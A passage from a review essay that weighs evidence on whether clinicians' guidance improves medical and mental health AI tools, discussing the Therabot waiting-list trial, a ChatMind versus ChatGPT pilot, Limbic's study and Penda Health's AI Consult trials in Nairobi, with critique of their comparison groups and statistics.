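Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of physician-written and machine-written rubrics is probably the closest test of whether models do as well without expert steering, because it used the same HealthBench conversations for both. But the machine-written rubrics matched the physicians' only when the machine had a physician's answer to work from, and the study included no rubrics written by lay people. Nori and colleagues also kept the number of examples fixed, but they changed only the prompt and tested only exam questions.

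Other studies add experts' work to a model's instead of replacing one with the other. *LLM4Sweat* (2025) describes a small model for people with hyperhidrosis (excessive sweating). Fine-tuning on synthetic data gave 82.5% accuracy, and refinement by experts raised this to 90.0%. The scores are consistent with an 80-question test, on which the gain would be six answers. A gain that small could be chance, and any extra training could also have helped. *Eeyore* (2025) describes a simulated depressed client trained first on preferences from a model and then on 250 from mental health professionals. After the first stage, the professionals still clearly preferred one of the two replies they were comparing in 82% of cases, so their choices gave the developers useful information. Zhao and Hu's test of LEKIA did not include a version without expert input.

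Researchers can hold the amount of data fixed when comparing different kinds. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) compares textbook-style material with clinical cases by giving models the same number of tokens of each. Nobody seems to have compared equal amounts of clinicians' and lay people's judgements of replies to someone in distress.

Such an experiment would need many ratings, because serious failures are rare. If 5% of replies were unsafe after training on lay people's judgements and 3% after training on clinicians', researchers would need ratings of about 1,500 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Adding a third version trained on a model's judgements would bring the total to about 4,500 ratings, or 150 hours of work at two minutes each. That is about a quarter of the time ClinAlign's physicians spent.

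## What trials with patients and clinics show

A reply that clinicians rate highly may still not help the person who receives it. Trials with patients can measure whether people get better, but what they show about expert guidance depends on what the comparison group received.

### Therabot

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, is the first mental health chatbot based on generative AI to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Its developers relied heavily on demonstrations, writing imaginary conversations between therapists and patients that used well-supported methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Team members, including a psychologist and a psychiatrist, reviewed the conversations, and engineers fine-tuned existing language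 models on them. *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?* (Tomasi, 2025) reports that more than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours developing Therabot, including far more than the work of writing and checking examples.

The team had first tried training on existing conversations. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told *MIT Technology Review* that a version trained on internet conversations answered depressed users by claiming to be depressed too. A version trained on transcripts of therapy sessions produced a lot of "hmm-hmm" and stock remarks about people's mothers. This suggests that the purpose-written dialogues mattered, but the evidence is a developer's recollection rather than a measured comparison.

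*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. The Therabot users spent more than six hours with it on average.

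Staff read the messages after Therabot had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

| Symptoms | Average change after eight weeks, Therabot | Average change, waiting list | Published effect size (d) at four and eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −7.93 points | −4.22 points | 0.85–0.90 |
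| Anxiety | −3.18 points | −1.11 points | 0.79–0.84 |
| Eating disorder concerns | −10.23 points | −3.70 points | 0.63–0.82 |

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.8 is large. The published effect sizes come from a statistical model, and a simpler calculation gives smaller ones. For depression, dividing the 3.71-point difference between the groups by the standard deviation of the changes (about 6 points) gives a d of about 0.62, which is still a worthwhile benefit.

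Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders, but these percentages cover only Therabot's users. People on the waiting list, who didn't use the chatbot, improved on depression by more than half as many points as users did, so crediting Therabot with the full 51% would overstate its effect by roughly a factor of two.

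### What a waiting list can and cannot show

People often seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever happens. Random assignment makes this about equally likely in both groups, so subtracting the waiting list's improvement removes it. The remaining difference combines several things:

Therabot − waiting list = attention and hope + a capable language model + the experts' dialogues + staff oversight

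The trial measured only the total. It shows that the whole programme helped, but the experts' dialogues might account for most of the benefit or none of it. The same difference could have appeared if participants had received daily prompts to talk to an ordinary chatbot. Separating the ingredients takes a different comparison group:

| Comparison group | What could explain a better result with the expert-trained chatbot |
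|---|---|
| Waiting list | Anything in the programme |
| Another activity that takes as much time | The chatbot, but not attention alone |
| A general-purpose chatbot | Anything the developers added or changed |
| The same chatbot without the experts' dialogues | The experts' dialogues |

The last row is an ablation, and nobody seems to have run one with patients.

A waiting list can also exaggerate the benefit. People on it may put off seeking other help because they expect treatment soon, and they may feel let down by having to wait. Participants also know which group they are in and usually rate their own symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 review of ten randomised trials, notes that participants cannot be kept unaware of their treatment because chatbots are so easy to recognise.

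Even so, a waiting list is often a realistic comparison. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson says that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Comparison with a waiting list can show whether the programme helps people who would otherwise get no care, but a developer deciding whether to pay clinicians for training dialogues needs to know which part of it helps.

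Chatbots tend to show a smaller advantage when the control group gets more help. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of trials with university students, found a moderate benefit for depression (0.41 standard deviations) when the control group received little or nothing. Two comparisons tested MYLO, an older program that does not use a large language model, against another conversational program. They found no reliable benefit, but they were too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

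*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review limited to generative AI. Across 20 randomised trials, chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, but a stricter calculation could not rule out that they had no effect. The reduction in anxiety was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 14 of the trials as having a high risk of bias, and few trials followed people for more than three months. Therabot's results are much better than the average for such chatbots, which could reflect its careful construction, its participants' more severe symptoms or its comparison with a waiting list.

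A trial's active control needs to be an effective treatment. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* describes a trial in which 995 distressed Israeli students used a chatbot called Kai, attended group therapy or joined a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users did better than the therapy group by 2.17 points and the waiting-list group by 2.15. So the group therapy, with about 20 students per session, did no more for anxiety than waiting. Kai's users improved by only about one point, and the rest of the difference arose because the other two groups got worse.

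### Clinician-built and general-purpose chatbots compared

The most useful trial for judging expert steering would randomly assign patients to a clinician-built chatbot or a general-purpose model, then compare their symptoms. No trial found so far does this with a chatbot that clinicians clearly built. The closest is a pilot by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*.

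Kuta and colleagues compared ChatMind, a commercial therapy app, with the free version of ChatGPT, which mostly ran GPT-4o. ChatMind follows solution-focused brief therapy, which helps people find small steps towards a goal. Its developers adapted a generative model with prompts and a specialised conversation structure, but the researchers do not say whether clinicians wrote any of this. ChatGPT users were told to talk to it about whatever bothered them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Both groups were meant to complete nine sessions in three weeks, while a third group received nothing.

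| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 60 | 43 |
| Completed all nine sessions | 39% | 62% | – |
| Completed the final survey | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| Change in depression compared with no chatbot (27-point scale) | −2.67 | −2.47 | – |

Both chatbots reduced depression significantly compared with no chatbot, though by less than the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest worthwhile change. ChatMind did 0.19 points better than the other chatbot, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse. It also had no significant advantage in anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

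This result doesn't show that the two chatbots are equally good. The data could not rule out a true advantage of two points for ChatMind, which would make it nearly twice as effective as ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues had planned for only enough people to detect a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2), a trial would need about 400 people in each group to complete the final survey. With dropout as high as in this pilot, it would have to recruit more than 600 per group.

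Participants were not seeking treatment, and the trial excluded anyone receiving psychiatric care. The researchers reported no safety incidents, but even if nobody among the 104 chatbot users came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%. ChatMind redirected users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on OpenAI's safeguards. The trial recruited some participants through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

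Limbic, a company that sells mental health AI, made a cleaner comparison but measured the quality of sessions instead of recovery. *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a company press release, describes a randomised study in which 227 participants talked to a human therapist, a general-purpose model, or the same kind of model with Limbic's "clinical reasoning" system added. Clinicians trained in CBT then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Sessions with Limbic's system scored 43% higher on a standard CBT scale than sessions with the models alone, and the clinicians preferred them 82.7% of the time.

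The underlying models were the same, so the added system probably caused the improvement. The press release doesn't separate the clinicians' contribution to that system from the engineering. A model that closely follows the structure of a CBT session will score well on a CBT scale whether or not the patient recovers.

Limbic reports recovery rates from nearly 9,000 users of its live service. Of those with the most exposure to its system, 51.7% recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. But users were not randomly assigned to more or less exposure, and people who are improving or more motivated may use the system more.

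### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Most evidence from ordinary clinics concerns tools that advise clinicians, not patients. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officers' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. It runs on GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so Penda's staff steer it through the prompt, which contains local guidelines and example warnings.

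Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much local adjustment it needed. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs in the background and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge. Deciding what deserved a red warning took repeated testing:

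- Missing vital signs, such as temperature, trigger a red warning because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis.
- Gaps in the patient's history had triggered too many red warnings. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinics' routine too drastically, so Penda relaxed the rule.
- Feedback from clinicians helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics didn't offer.

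A doctor in another country could have written medically correct rules and still produced a tool that Penda's clinicians ignored.

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. For the main results, independent physicians rated records from a random sample of visits after the first month, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

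How Penda introduced the tool may have mattered as much as the prompt. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings.

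Patients' own reports differed much less between the groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

The physicians who counted errors saw only the written record, so AI Consult could lower the count without improving care if it prompted clinicians to write down advice they would have given anyway. The physicians also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). This disagreement makes the estimates less precise, but it is unlikely to have created the difference in errors, because the physicians didn't know which clinicians had used the tool. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians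 and took part in the analysis.

### The later randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

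Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The trial found no clear benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice.

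As in the earlier study, records improved more clearly than outcomes. Reviewers were more likely to judge the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, but the trial found no improvement in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or managed high blood pressure.

Clinicians often did not follow good advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians intensively during the 2025 study. If clinicians had used the tool more, it might have helped patients more, but clinicians could also have come to rely on the unsafe warnings.

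Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, says the tool prompted her to refer a baby whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Missing the defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

Reviewers found no link between the tool and the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions during the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

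Both Nairobi studies compared AI Consult with no AI, and the Therabot trial compared its chatbot with a waiting list, so none of them separates the effect of expert guidance from the effect of the model. In Nairobi, a third group of clinicians using GPT-4o with a generic prompt would have shown how much Penda's local guidelines and carefully chosen warnings added.
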